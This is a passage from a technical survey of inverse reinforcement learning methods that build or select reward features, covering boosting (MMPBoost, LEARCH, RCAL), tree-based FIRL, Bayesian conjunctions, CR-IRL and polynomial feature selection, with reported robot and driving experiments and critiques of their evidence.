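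Whether boosting works here depends on the form of the weak learner. If a tree has a single split, on speed or on police, each side contains one label of 1 and one of -1 with equal weight, so the tree does no better than guessing. More rounds don't help, because a sum of one-split trees on yes/no features is only a weighted sum of those features. Even a two-level tree can fail if the software grows it one split at a time and stops when a split brings no immediate improvement. If police are near only a quarter of the time, the labels are no longer balanced, so splitting on speed improves the fit and the tree can then split on police.

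### What MMPBoost learned from images, drives and footsteps

Ratliff and colleagues first tried the algorithm on paths that people had drawn on overhead images. The base features were a grey image, five blurred copies of it with increasing amounts of blur, and a constant. Linear planning could only add and subtract these copies. It settled on a high cost almost everywhere, so its paths were nearly straight lines. MMPBoost used regression trees with ten leaves and came much closer to the human paths on an image of a different area. Its first new feature was largely a road detector, although nobody had told it which pixels were roads. (The paper's account of this experiment swaps the two labels, which only reverses the sign of the feature.)

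MMPBoost also did better than linear planning that used extra features hand-engineered for this imagery, which surprised the researchers. The evidence for these results comes from a single held-out region, with example paths and learning curves.

The next experiment used recordings of an experienced operator who drove a large robot by remote control through several kilometres of rough terrain. The robot's laser scanners and cameras supplied base features such as ground height, slope, colour and the density of laser points at different heights. The researchers cut the recordings into 301 examples, each covering the area within 10 metres of the robot. They had to guess what the operator intended at each moment, so they assumed it was what the robot did over the next 10 metres.

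The researchers compared MMPBoost with the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned by hand over weeks of field testing. MMPBoost started with that system's feature maps and added classification trees with eight leaves. After a few rounds, its average loss was well below the engineered system's. In one example, the engineered system took a short cut through dense woods, while the learned system stayed on the narrow path, as the operator had. However, the researchers describe no held-out drives for this comparison, and the learned system was trained on the same loss used to score both systems.

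In the third application, the expert was another program. A footstep planner for a legged robot finds good routes over difficult ground, but it searches slowly because it must consider the position of every foot. MMPBoost learned a cost map from terrain heights so that a simple two-dimensional planner would reproduce the footstep planner's body paths. The simple planner's estimate of the remaining cost then guided the footstep planner's search. The researchers compared this estimate with two others: the straight-line distance to the goal and the estimate from a two-dimensional planner with a hand-engineered cost map.

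The table below gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. The speed-up is the ratio of search nodes examined. The extra cost corresponds loosely to the number of additional footsteps, so negative values favour MMPBoost. "Inflated" means the researchers multiplied the estimate by about 2.5, as is common in practice. Best-first search uses only the estimate.

| Robot and search | Compared with | Speed-up | Extra cost |
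|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, not inflated | Straight line | 123.39 (270.97) | 0.91 (10.08) |
| Biped, not inflated | Engineered | 20.31 (33.11) | -0.69 (6.7) |
| Biped, inflated | Straight line | 10.55 (17.51) | 9.82 (11.78) |
| Biped, inflated | Engineered | 11.26 (32.07) | 2.55 (6.82) |
| Biped, best-first | Straight line | 272.99 (1601.62) | -609.66 (5315.03) |
| Biped, best-first | Engineered | 6.4 (17.85) | 3.42 (37.97) |
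| Quadruped, inflated | Straight line | 2.19 (2.24) | 3.69 (7.39) |
| Quadruped, inflated | Engineered | 3.51 (4.11) | -4.34 (8.93) |

In every row, the standard deviation of the speed-up is larger than the mean. A speed-up can't be negative, so a few very large gains must be pulling the mean above the typical gain, probably on maps where the rival search got stuck. Still, the search with the uninflated learned estimate was always faster on 90 held-out biped problems. In the inflated setting, the biped search was about ten times as fast with the learned estimate as with straight-line distance, but its plans were roughly ten footsteps longer.

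### LEARCH: boosting the logarithm of the cost

A* and many other planners need positive costs. Linear maximum margin planning can push its weights back into the permitted range after each update, and MMPBoost inherits this by running the linear method inside every round. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues replaced this arrangement with a simpler family of algorithms called LEARCH. It applies boosting to the logarithm of the cost:

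$$c_t(b) = e^{s_t(b)}, \qquad s_{t+1}(b) = s_t(b) + \alpha_t h_t(b)$$

The initial log-cost $s_0$ is zero, so every cost starts at 1. In each round, LEARCH runs the loss-augmented planner on every example, labels the points as MMPBoost does, trains a single regressor $h_t$ on all of them, and adds it to the log-cost with step size $\alpha_t$. Each cost is the exponential of its log-cost, so it is always positive and needs no correction.

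For the driver, the first loss-augmented plan again contains the opposite of the expert's choices, and the same two-level tree separates the planner's choices from the expert's. A step of 0.5 raises the cost of the planner's choices to 1.65 and lowers the cost of the expert's to 0.61. The gap of 1.04 exceeds the required margin of 1, so the next plan matches the demonstration and learning stops.

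The updates multiply costs instead of adding to them. Ten steps of 0.5 in the same direction, each added to the logarithm of the cost, raise a cost from 1 to about 148. Ratliff and his co-authors consider such a range natural for robots, where one patch of ground may be slightly inconvenient and another wreck the vehicle.

Ratliff and colleagues also prove that the update moves the cost function in a descent direction. If the functional gradient at some point is $g$, an exact update multiplies the cost there by $e^{-\lambda g}$, with step size $\lambda > 0$. This lowers the cost where $g$ is positive and raises it where $g$ is negative, so the change always has a positive inner product with the negative gradient. The proof covers only exact gradients. A weak learner approximates the gradient, and they leave for future work the question of when that approximation works well.

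LEARCH's objective has no complexity penalty. Each round adds another function to the learned cost function, so stopping early limits its complexity instead. Using a simple weak learner also slows how quickly that complexity grows.

Part of the benefit comes from the exponential rather than from new features. If every $h_t$ is linear in the original features, the final cost is $e^{w\cdot\phi}$, with one weight per feature as before. Ratliff and colleagues tested this version on an overhead image whose only features were blurred copies of its grey values. Planning with a linear cost again produced nearly shortest paths, but the exponential of a weighted sum generalised well after six iterations. This makes the earlier image experiment harder to interpret, because a linear cost on such features may fail because its range is too narrow, which can be fixed without building a road detector.

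The driver example still needs the combined feature, though, because with the exponential, going faster would multiply the cost by the same factor whether or not police are near.

With linear regressors and the squared-error criterion, the weights follow

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,C_t^{-1} g_t, \qquad C_t = \sum_i F_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_i + \rho_i^*)\,F_i^\top,$$

where $g_t$ is the ordinary subgradient, $\eta_t$ is the step size and the matrix $C_t$ measures how large the features are along the two paths. Dividing by it removes a nuisance of the linear method, in which a feature recorded in smaller units, and so with larger numbers, could dominate the result.

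*Learning to Search*, written by the developers of both LEARCH and MMPBoost, reports that LEARCH is simpler, reliably converges faster and tends to find better solutions. The paper gives no measurements comparing the two directly; its curves compare the log-linear version of LEARCH with linear planning. LEARCH keeps one idea from MMPBoost. It can use linear regressors until progress stops, then train one nonlinear regressor and add its output to the feature list, so that later linear steps can adjust its weight.

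### Demonstrations that no cost function can explain

People give imperfect demonstrations. For example, someone who draws a path around an obstacle may leave far more room than necessary. If all the ground along the way has the same features, a shorter path has a lower total cost under every positive cost function, so no such function makes the demonstration optimal.

Suppose the drawn path crosses 12 cells of identical grass and the planner's path crosses 10. The labels on grass add up to $10 - 12 = -2$, which lowers the cost of grass. The planner's path still crosses 10 cells in the next round, so the cost falls again, and it keeps falling in later rounds. These repeated cuts can distort what the learner has inferred from better demonstrations, such as that people prefer the road to the grass.

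Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, proposed dividing each path's counts by their total size before comparing them. In the example, this gives $10/10 - 12/12 = 0$, so the cost of grass does not change. *Learning to Search* has a closely related version, and Ratliff and colleagues prove that its direction has a positive inner product with the original direction unless the two sets of counts are proportional. This version reduced the loss on held-out paths.

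Another correction treats the hand-drawn demonstration as approximate. The learner compares the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the demonstration, so small wobbles in the drawing no longer matter. This makes the objective non-convex, with possible poor local minima, but the researchers got satisfactory results whenever they had more than a few examples. Corridors also lowered the validation loss when they were not too wide.

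### LEARCH on robots

The smaller case studies in *Learning to Search* use small neural networks as weak learners. One predicts where a four-legged robot should put its next foot, choosing among 961 positions from features of the terrain and the robot's stance. The training data came from a person who steered the robot over rough ground. The learned costs were low on stable cracks in the rock, which that person had also favoured, and on flat ground they still reflected the limits of the robot's reach. The other used 23 demonstrations to learn how a robot hand should grasp an object, and a model trained on the other 22 made each prediction. Ratliff and colleagues report that the method typically generalised well, but they present the results of both studies as pictures, without error rates or a comparison with another method.

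The main test was on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle for extreme terrain. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) explains why writing its cost function by hand was laborious. Each location can have dozens of features with no obvious relation to cost, few engineers know both the perception and planning systems well enough to tune the function, and any change to the perception system means starting again. For maps made from satellite and aerial data, tuning by hand usually took an engineer several days per site. With LEARCH, an engineer could draw example paths once and reuse them for any subset of the available data.

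The researchers tried linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and linear regressors with a few tree features added, as in MMPBoost. The last combination worked best overall. Purely nonlinear regressors often overfit despite early stopping and weak learners, doing better on the training paths but worse on new ones. The best combination resembles the functions engineers tended to write by hand, which were mostly linear with special treatment for a few cases.

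On an area of about 60 square kilometres, the learned cost map had an average validation loss of 0.551, compared with 0.675 for an engineered map. The validation paths came from a team member who had not worked directly on either map. The team then drove Crusher over two courses several months apart, changing only the map it received beforehand:

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
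|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

The costs in this table come from Crusher's onboard sensors, which see the ground in much more detail than a satellite. With the learned map, the vehicle drove slightly further but accumulated 23% less cost on one course and 15% less on the other. On the second course, the engineered map led it through a worse spot than any it encountered without a map. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two courses, and the onboard cost function used for scoring was also hand-engineered. LEARCH became the default way to make Crusher's maps in 2007 and 2008, and the vehicle drove more than 600 kilometres with them in tests monitored by the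 project's sponsor.

In *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) extended the approach from fixed overhead maps to onboard sensor data, which are incomplete and change as the robot drives. They tested it over hundreds of kilometres.

### Boosting without a planner

MMPBoost and LEARCH run a planner on every example in every round. That is affordable with A* on a map, but difficult when the problem is large or nobody knows the transition probabilities. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid planning altogether. Their method, RCAL, learns a score $q(s,a)$ for each action and selects the action with the highest score. On its own, this would be ordinary classification with a margin:

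$$J(q) = \frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\left[\max_a\{q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a_i,a)\} - q(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the expert's action in state $s_i$, $N_E$ is the number of expert decisions, and the loss $l$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. This objective ignores where actions lead. To bring that in, Piot and his co-authors interpret $q$ as the optimal action value, which is the discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ and then behaving optimally. Any such function implies a reward. For a recorded transition from $s_j$ through $a_j$ to $s'_j$, one can estimate it as

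$$\hat R_q(j) = q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma\max_a q(s'_j,a).$$

RCAL adds a penalty to the objective, equal to a constant times the average absolute value of these estimates. The penalty favours scores that imply a reward close to zero in most places. Computing it requires only recorded transitions, which can come from any behaviour, including random actions.

The boosting step again trains a tree on labelled points, then subtracts a multiple of the tree from the scores. The expert's action gets the label -1, and the action with the highest loss-augmented score gets 1. The recorded transitions supply more labels. When a transition implies a positive reward, these labels lower the score of its action and raise the best score in the following state, which brings the implied reward towards zero. The penalty makes the objective non-convex, so RCAL is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

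Piot and colleagues tested RCAL, using 30 classification trees, in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. The expert's reward was higher for driving fast, lower for leaving the road and lower still for collisions. They compared RCAL with several methods, including two IRL methods and boosted classification, which is RCAL without its penalty term. Over 100 sets of five demonstrations, they measured the share of the expert's value that each learned policy lost.

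With expert data only, RCAL did better than boosted classification, and the IRL methods did poorly. The IRL methods needed a separate algorithm to turn each reward into a policy, and it failed to converge on so little data, so their poor results don't necessarily mean that the rewards were bad. When the data also included 100 short trajectories of random driving, SCIRL, one of the IRL methods, performed about as well as RCAL, though RCAL reached that level with shorter demonstrations. Both did much better than boosted classification.

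SCIRL used 3,645 features in this test, one for each combination of 9 positions of the car, 27 positions of the nearest other car, 3 speeds and 5 actions. RCAL used 30 trees. The comparison therefore shows that boosting can work with a compact description, but it does not test whether boosting can make up for a missing feature, because SCIRL was not missing any.

The other experiment used 100 Garnets, which are randomly generated decision processes, with two to five state dimensions and up to 100,000 states. RCAL performed best on average. It beat boosted classification only slightly with expert data alone, but clearly when random trajectories were also available. Ten trees were enough for good results. But the reward was 1 in a tenth of the states and 0 elsewhere, and RCAL's penalty favours sparse rewards like this. The highway reward was also fairly sparse, so the results don't establish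 how well RCAL would do when most states carry some reward.

What RCAL learns is also harder to transfer to a new environment than what the planning methods learn. A planner can use a cost function learned by LEARCH directly on a new map. RCAL's trees represent action values, which depend on the environment's transitions as well as on what the expert wants. To use them in an environment with different transitions, one would first have to extract the implied reward and then solve the new problem with it.

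### Tree-shaped rewards since then

Later work on tree rewards has focused more on making them readable. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns a reward tree from people's preferences between examples of behaviour instead of from demonstrations. A person can inspect the tree for mistakes. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) reports that a developed version of the method was broadly competitive with neural networks on high-dimensional tasks and fairly robust to scarce or corrupted preference data.

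*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) presents such trees as a compromise between linear rewards, which can express too little, and neural networks, which people can't interpret. The method estimates the returns of whole trajectories from the preferences, uses these estimates to predict rewards at the leaves, grows the tree and then prunes it. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, so a reader can trace any reward back through a short series of tests. A boosted sum of 30 trees has no single path to trace, so it is harder to interpret.

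Some recent methods leave the choice of learner open. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each action and repeated regressions to estimate a value function, then computes the reward from that value function with a formula. RCAL also derives the reward from a value function, but this method uses an explicit convention to select one reward among the many that explain the same behaviour. The paper names boosting as one way to carry out the regressions gradually, and its error bounds are not tied to neural networks. However, its main comparison uses neural networks, so it contains little evidence about trees.

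*Policy as Data* (2026) includes a small study in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The study uses the boosting software XGBoost to add one tree after each batch of data. The policy's action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the trees' scaled sum, much as LEARCH's costs are the exponential of a sum of weak learners. But these trees add up advantages (how much better an action is than the policy's average), and the study uses no demonstrations.

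## Constructing and selecting features from a larger set

Boosting adds features to a short initial list, while other methods start with many candidates, combine the relevant ones and drop the rest. With these methods, a designer can include a property without knowing whether the expert cares about it, provided the algorithm can identify the relevant candidates.

### FIRL: features from the regions of a tree

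*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced an algorithm called FIRL. A person supplies a large collection of component features, such as whether a car is in the right lane. FIRL uses them to divide all situations into regions, and each region becomes a feature that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm alternates between finding a reward and redrawing the regions.

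To find the reward, Levine and colleagues solve a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient standard solvers. It looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations and lies as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features:

$$\min_{R,V}\ \|R - \Pi R\|^2$$

Here $\Pi R$ is the nearest reward that the current features can express. When the features are separate regions, $\Pi$ replaces each reward by the average over its region, so the program penalises variation within regions. The values $V$ of the states appear in the constraints. In every demonstrated state, the expert's action $a_E$ has to beat each alternative $a$ by a margin $\epsilon$:

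$$R(s,a_E) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_E)V(s') \ \ge\ R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s') + \epsilon$$

Without the margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy this constraint with no variation. The solution doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the current features. Where it differs from such a sum, the regions are too coarse to explain what the expert did.

A regression tree then predicts this reward from the component features. It splits regions in which the reward varies and merges regions that don't need separate values. Each leaf corresponds to a series of answers about the components, so the new feature is a logical conjunction of those answers. Components that the tree never splits on don't affect the reward. For the driver who likes speed except near police, the tree could split on speed and then split the fast situations by whether police are near, which produces a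 leaf for "fast and near police".

The example also shows what merging can do. Suppose FIRL starts with a single region and a margin of 1. The driver's speed has no effect on where police turn up, so future values cancel out of the constraints, and the quadratic program gives the rewards in the second column:

| Situation | Quadratic program | Slow situations merged | Fast situations merged |
|---|---|---|---|
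| Fast, police not near | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast, police near | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, police not near | -0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Slow, police near | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Merging the two slow situations gives exactly half the driver's true reward, with three regions. Three regions would still be enough if the list had 18 more yes/no features that didn't affect the reward. But merging the two fast situations explains the driver's choices of speed equally well. A driver with that reward who could choose a route would seek out police cars and drive slowly past them. Both trees fit the demonstrations, so the choice between them depends on how the software grows and merges branches.

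The finished features are readable. Levine and colleagues point out that the reward can also be transferred to any new environment where the component features are defined.

### The highway test with distractors

On the FIRL project website, Levine and colleagues compare FIRL with MMPBoost on a simulated highway, using two expert drivers. The "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police, much like the driver in the running example. The features include many distractors.

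MMPBoost used decision trees of depth 5 and ran for 8 rounds. Its initial linear fit received all the features, so Levine and colleagues also tried two versions that began with only one feature and could add the others through the trees. Version S began with an indicator for driving at speed 1, version L began with an indicator for the middle lane, and both ran for 16 rounds. In the table, "errors" are the percentage of mispredicted actions and "distance" is the gap between the learned and expert feature expectations.

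| Method | Lawful: errors | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: errors | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, version S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, version L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
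| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL and linear planning had similar error rates, which differed by about 4 percentage points for the lawful driver, but the other measures showed a clear difference. FIRL drove at nearly the expert's speed, while standard MMPBoost and linear planning slowed to speed 1 after a short distance. Boosting brought no noticeable benefit here.

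Version S matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but average speed does not indicate where a driver speeds. In videos, Version S sometimes sped in the right lane. The version trained on the outlaw often sped near police.

Levine and colleagues attribute the result to MMPBoost's lack of feature selection. They add that its classifiers use only the expert's path and the planner's current path, while FIRL's quadratic program covers the whole state space and can account for a new feature's effects elsewhere. The one-feature versions support this second explanation. They still go wrong even though their linear fits start without distractors, so an overloaded initial fit can't be the whole problem.

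FIRL's own developers ran this test. They designed the highway and the distractors and chose the settings for MMPBoost, although they tried several. They report no error bars and did not include LEARCH. The test shows that boosting can fail with many distractors, but one highway is not enough to establish how often it does.

### A prior over conjunctions

Because FIRL's regions don't overlap, each state has exactly one active feature. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) removes this restriction. Its method also builds conjunctions from yes/no features, called atomic features, but several conjunctions can hold at once. The driver's reward then needs only "fast", with a weight of 1, and "fast and near police", with a weight of -2.

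Each atomic feature can be absent from a conjunction, present or negated, so $M$ atomic features give $3^M$ possible conjunctions, or about 600 trillion for 31 features. Instead of enumerating them, Choi and Kim define a prior, a probability distribution over lists of conjunctions that reflects how plausible each list is before any demonstrations are seen. The prior favours lists that use few atomic features, and it makes each feature used in a conjunction equally likely to be present or negated.

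The number of conjunctions comes from the Indian buffet process, a distribution over tables with an unlimited number of columns. The process goes through the atomic features in order. The $m$-th one joins each existing conjunction with a probability equal to the number of atomic features already in it, divided by $m$. It also starts some new conjunctions, on average $\alpha/m$ of them. The expected total is

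$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1M\right),$$

which for $\alpha = 1$ and 31 atomic features is about 4. The list can still grow longer if the demonstrations call for it.

To judge how well a list explains the demonstrations, Choi and Kim assume that the expert usually picks good actions:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then behaving optimally under the proposed reward, and $\eta$ sets how reliable the expert is. The algorithm repeatedly changes one part of the list or one weight at random, so that it spends most of its time on lists that fit both the prior and the demonstrations. It then averages the rewards it has visited. This takes a lot of computation, because every proposed change to the reward requires computing new optimal values.

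The first test used a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. With four colours, there were 128 atomic features, each recording whether the nearest object of a given colour was closer than a given distance. The true reward was 1 for cells close to both colour 1 and colour 2, -2 for cells close to colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. The method outperformed FIRL and described the reward with 4 features, compared with FIRL's 21. It did about as well as a kernel method when the expert was optimal, and better than both FIRL and the kernel method when the expert took random actions a fifth of the time.

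Two of the four features depend on colour 3, a distractor that has no effect on the true reward, and this distorts the learned reward over part of the map. In cells less than 9 cells from a colour 3 object, the learned rewards are 8.61 for the good cells and -18.82 for the bad ones, close to the true ratio of 1 to -2. Farther away, they are 9.12 and -11.02.

The second test was a highway on which the expert drove as fast as possible but avoided the two highest speeds near police. Choi and Kim used 31 atomic features for speed, lane and the distance to different kinds of vehicle. Their method again did better than FIRL, but slightly worse than the kernel method. FIRL's reward looked very different from the true one. This suggests that FIRL's success with distractors doesn't carry over to every similar problem, although Choi and Kim were testing their own method, and their highway was a later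 version of the one used in the comparison with MMPBoost.

The third test used real drivers. Choi and Kim took 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis and predicted the route from each trip's start to its destination. The atomic features described the road segments and the turns. All results come from withheld trips:

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
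| Weights set by counting features | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, atomic features | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL, atomic features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| Choi and Kim's method | 86.28% | 48.70% |

Bayesian IRL is the closest comparison because it uses the same model of the expert but doesn't construct features. Adding the new features raised the share of the route predicted correctly by 1.8 percentage points, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two estimates are independent. The small gain makes sense because six of the nine learned features are single atomic features or the negation of one, so a weighted sum of the atomic features already captures much of what these drivers care about. Choi and Kim left FIRL out of this test because it was hard to adapt to trips with different destinations.

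### Features derived from the expert's policy

FIRL and Choi and Kim's method both need the transition probabilities and a list of components. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) introduces CR-IRL, which needs neither and derives features from the expert's behaviour.

It begins by copying the expert. From the demonstrations, it fits a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. If this policy is the best of its kind, a small change to any parameter can't improve the return, so the gradient of the return is zero:

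$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\theta(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) = 0$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ contains the policy's visitation counts, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy. Everything except $Q$ can be estimated from the demonstrations. This leaves a set of linear equations in $Q$, one for each parameter, and standard linear algebra gives a basis for their solutions.

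Metelli and colleagues turn these value functions into reward features by subtracting the policy's average value in each state. This relies on reward shaping, which adds a term derived from a function of the state to the reward without changing the optimal policy.

A zero gradient also occurs at a minimum or a saddle point, so CR-IRL examines the second derivatives of the return for each feature. It keeps features for which the expert's policy is a maximum, reverses the sign of those for which it is a minimum, and discards the rest. It then sets the weights so that the return drops steeply as the policy parameters move away from the expert's. This resembles the margin in maximum margin planning.

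The method leaves out a feature list, but a person still chooses the form of the policy, and this choice matters just as much. Suppose police are near half the time, and a single parameter controls how often the driver follows the rule "fast on a clear road, slow near police". If the driver follows it 90% of the time, the equation becomes

$$[Q(\text{clear},\text{fast}) - Q(\text{clear},\text{slow})] + [Q(\text{near},\text{slow}) - Q(\text{near},\text{fast})] = 0.$$

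Under the true reward, each bracket equals 1, so the true reward is not a solution. The equation treats the driver's lapses as deliberate and allows only rewards that give the driver no reason to follow the rule more often. A more flexible policy can make this problem worse. If every choice has its own parameter, the only solutions are functions of the state alone, and subtracting the average value makes the reward zero everywhere. CR-IRL therefore needs a policy model that is simple enough to allow some nonzero rewards and accurate enough that at least one of them is good.

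Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL on three simulated tasks. In Taxi, where an agent picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination, they used 100 demonstrations. Some experts acted at random 10% of the time, so the policy model included a fixed share of random actions. An agent trained on CR-IRL's reward learned faster than one trained on the true reward. Maximum entropy IRL did poorly with the same constructed features, partly because it relied on a badly estimated transition model.

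The other tasks were a linear control problem and Car on the Hill, in which a car must reach the top of a slope. With 20 demonstrations for each, CR-IRL's reward again led to faster learning than the true reward. On Car on the Hill, it also produced a better policy than copying the expert directly did.

Faster learning is useful, but it doesn't mean the method recovered the true reward. CR-IRL's reward measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, so the learner gets immediate feedback about consequences that would otherwise show up many steps later. The reward is also defined only for situations the expert visited. For others, Metelli and colleagues interpolate from nearby situations or assign a penalty.

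### Polynomial candidates and automatic selection

In continuous control problems, a state is a list of numbers such as angles and speeds, and obvious yes/no components are hard to find. The 2024 method by Baimukashev and colleagues, which did much better than hand-picked features on CartPole, uses the $d$ state variables, their squares and their pairwise products as candidate features. This gives $d + d(d+1)/2$ candidates, or 27 for Acrobot's six variables.

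The choice has a statistical justification. If the features are the state variables $s$ and all their products, matching the expert's feature averages reproduces both $E[s]$ and $E[ss^\top]$. The covariance matrix, which describes how much the variables vary and how they vary together, is

$$\mathrm{cov}(s) = E[ss^\top] - E[s]\,E[s]^\top,$$

so it matches too. The learner thus visits states with the same means and covariances as the expert's.

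In the driving example, the list includes the missing product, *fast × police*. The three drivers with identical totals for speed and police have totals of 0, 2.5 and 5 for the product, so also matching the product's total singles out the best driver. Quadratic features still can't distinguish distributions that differ only in higher moments, such as skewness.

Baimukashev and colleagues choose among the candidates using the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability increases linearly with its total reward. A feature that matters to the reward should therefore help predict which trajectories are likely. They estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations with a smoothed histogram, then multiply these probabilities along each trajectory to estimate the trajectory's probability. They test each candidate separately with an F-statistic, which measures how well that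 feature alone predicts the log-probability, and keep the highest-ranked ones. This requires no planning, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of candidates.

The ranking picks out better features as well as shortening the list. Random subsets of the candidates scored -846.87 on Pendulum, 8.41 on CartPole and -499.83 on Acrobot, far below the selected features on all three tasks. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the full list scored about as well as the selected features, but selection brought the states the learner visited closer to the expert's.

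However, if a driver never speeds near police, *fast × police* totals zero in every demonstration. A feature that never varies can't correlate with anything, so ranking features by this criterion on the expert's data alone would miss the one product the reward needs. A state may also be common because the physics of the system often lead there, rather than because it is rewarding.

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2025) revises the method to address the first problem. It adds trajectories from a poorly trained policy and gives them low probability labels, drawn from the bottom tenth of the expert's range. With these trajectories included, *fast × police* would vary and correlate with low labels. The paper calls the selection unsupervised because it uses no true rewards, but someone still has to supply behaviour known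 to be bad. The new version also estimates the probability of each state given the previous one, instead of treating the states as independent, and includes products of three variables.

They tested it on four simulated robots that have to move forward: Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. All products of up to three variables would number 4,059 for Ant, which has 27 state variables. The selected lists had between 10 and 20 features. The scores below are averages under the true reward, over ten trajectories with three random seeds:

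| Features or method | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 1,681 | 1,222 | 1,157 | 4,923 |
| Random subset | -777 | 471 | 46 | -213 |
| Hand-picked | 1,095 | 975 | 1,233 | 4,991 |
| Selected automatically | 2,236 | 2,110 | 3,108 | 5,514 |
| GAIL (neural network) | -389 | 628 | 872 | 2,186 |
| AIRL (neural network) | -1,189 | 1,289 | 1,856 | 5,264 |
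| Expert | 1,970 | 2,901 | 4,242 | 6,806 |

The gains on Hopper and Walker2d are large, though the learned policies reach only 73% of the expert's score. On Ant, the ranking is uncertain because the standard deviations are close to 1,000 for the selected features, the state variables and the expert alike. The hand-picked features were the best of several attempts, yet they did worse than the plain state variables on two of the four tasks and only slightly better on the others. As in the 2024 study, the people who picked these features were also proposing the alternative.

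A short polynomial is also easy to inspect and change. The reward for HalfCheetah has 12 terms, several of which contain the robot's forward speed. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight of one speed term, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved the original weight, it fell to 0.09. The effect is in the expected direction but noisy, since the average speeds have standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18. The researchers have not tested the method on real robots, human demonstrations or images.

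### What the candidates still decide

FIRL and Choi and Kim's method both work with yes/no components, so somebody has to turn continuous quantities into conditions such as "police closer than 3 cells". If the important distance falls between two of the chosen thresholds, no conjunction of these conditions can recover it. A penalty that changes gradually with distance has to be approximated in steps, with a separate condition for each step.

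Some simple rules also take many conjunctions to express. Suppose a driver speeds only when the next exit is closer than the nearest police car, and both distances are whole numbers from 0 to 31. A single comparison of the two distances states this rule. If each condition can test only one distance, the rule takes 31 conjunctions, from "the exit is at 0 and police are farther than 0" to "the exit is at 30 and police are farther than 30". A learner with few demonstrations may never see most of these cases.

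Polynomials, by contrast, handle smooth changes well, but a penalty that starts abruptly two cells from a police car is hard to approximate with them. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest adding other families of functions, such as waves or local bumps, to the candidates. That would allow a wider range of reward functions, but a person would still choose the families.

All these candidate features are built from recorded quantities. The robot experiments show that this can be enough even when the recorded quantities are not the ones in the true reward. That reward uses the distance moved forward and the joint torques. The state includes neither the robot's forward position nor the torques, but it does include forward speed, which is a good substitute for distance. A car without a police detector may have no such substitute, in which case somebody has to notice the missing measurement and supply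 it.

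## Asking a person or a language model for a missing feature

A feature can come from demonstrations, from a person who knows what matters in the task, or from a language model trained on text in which people describe what matters.

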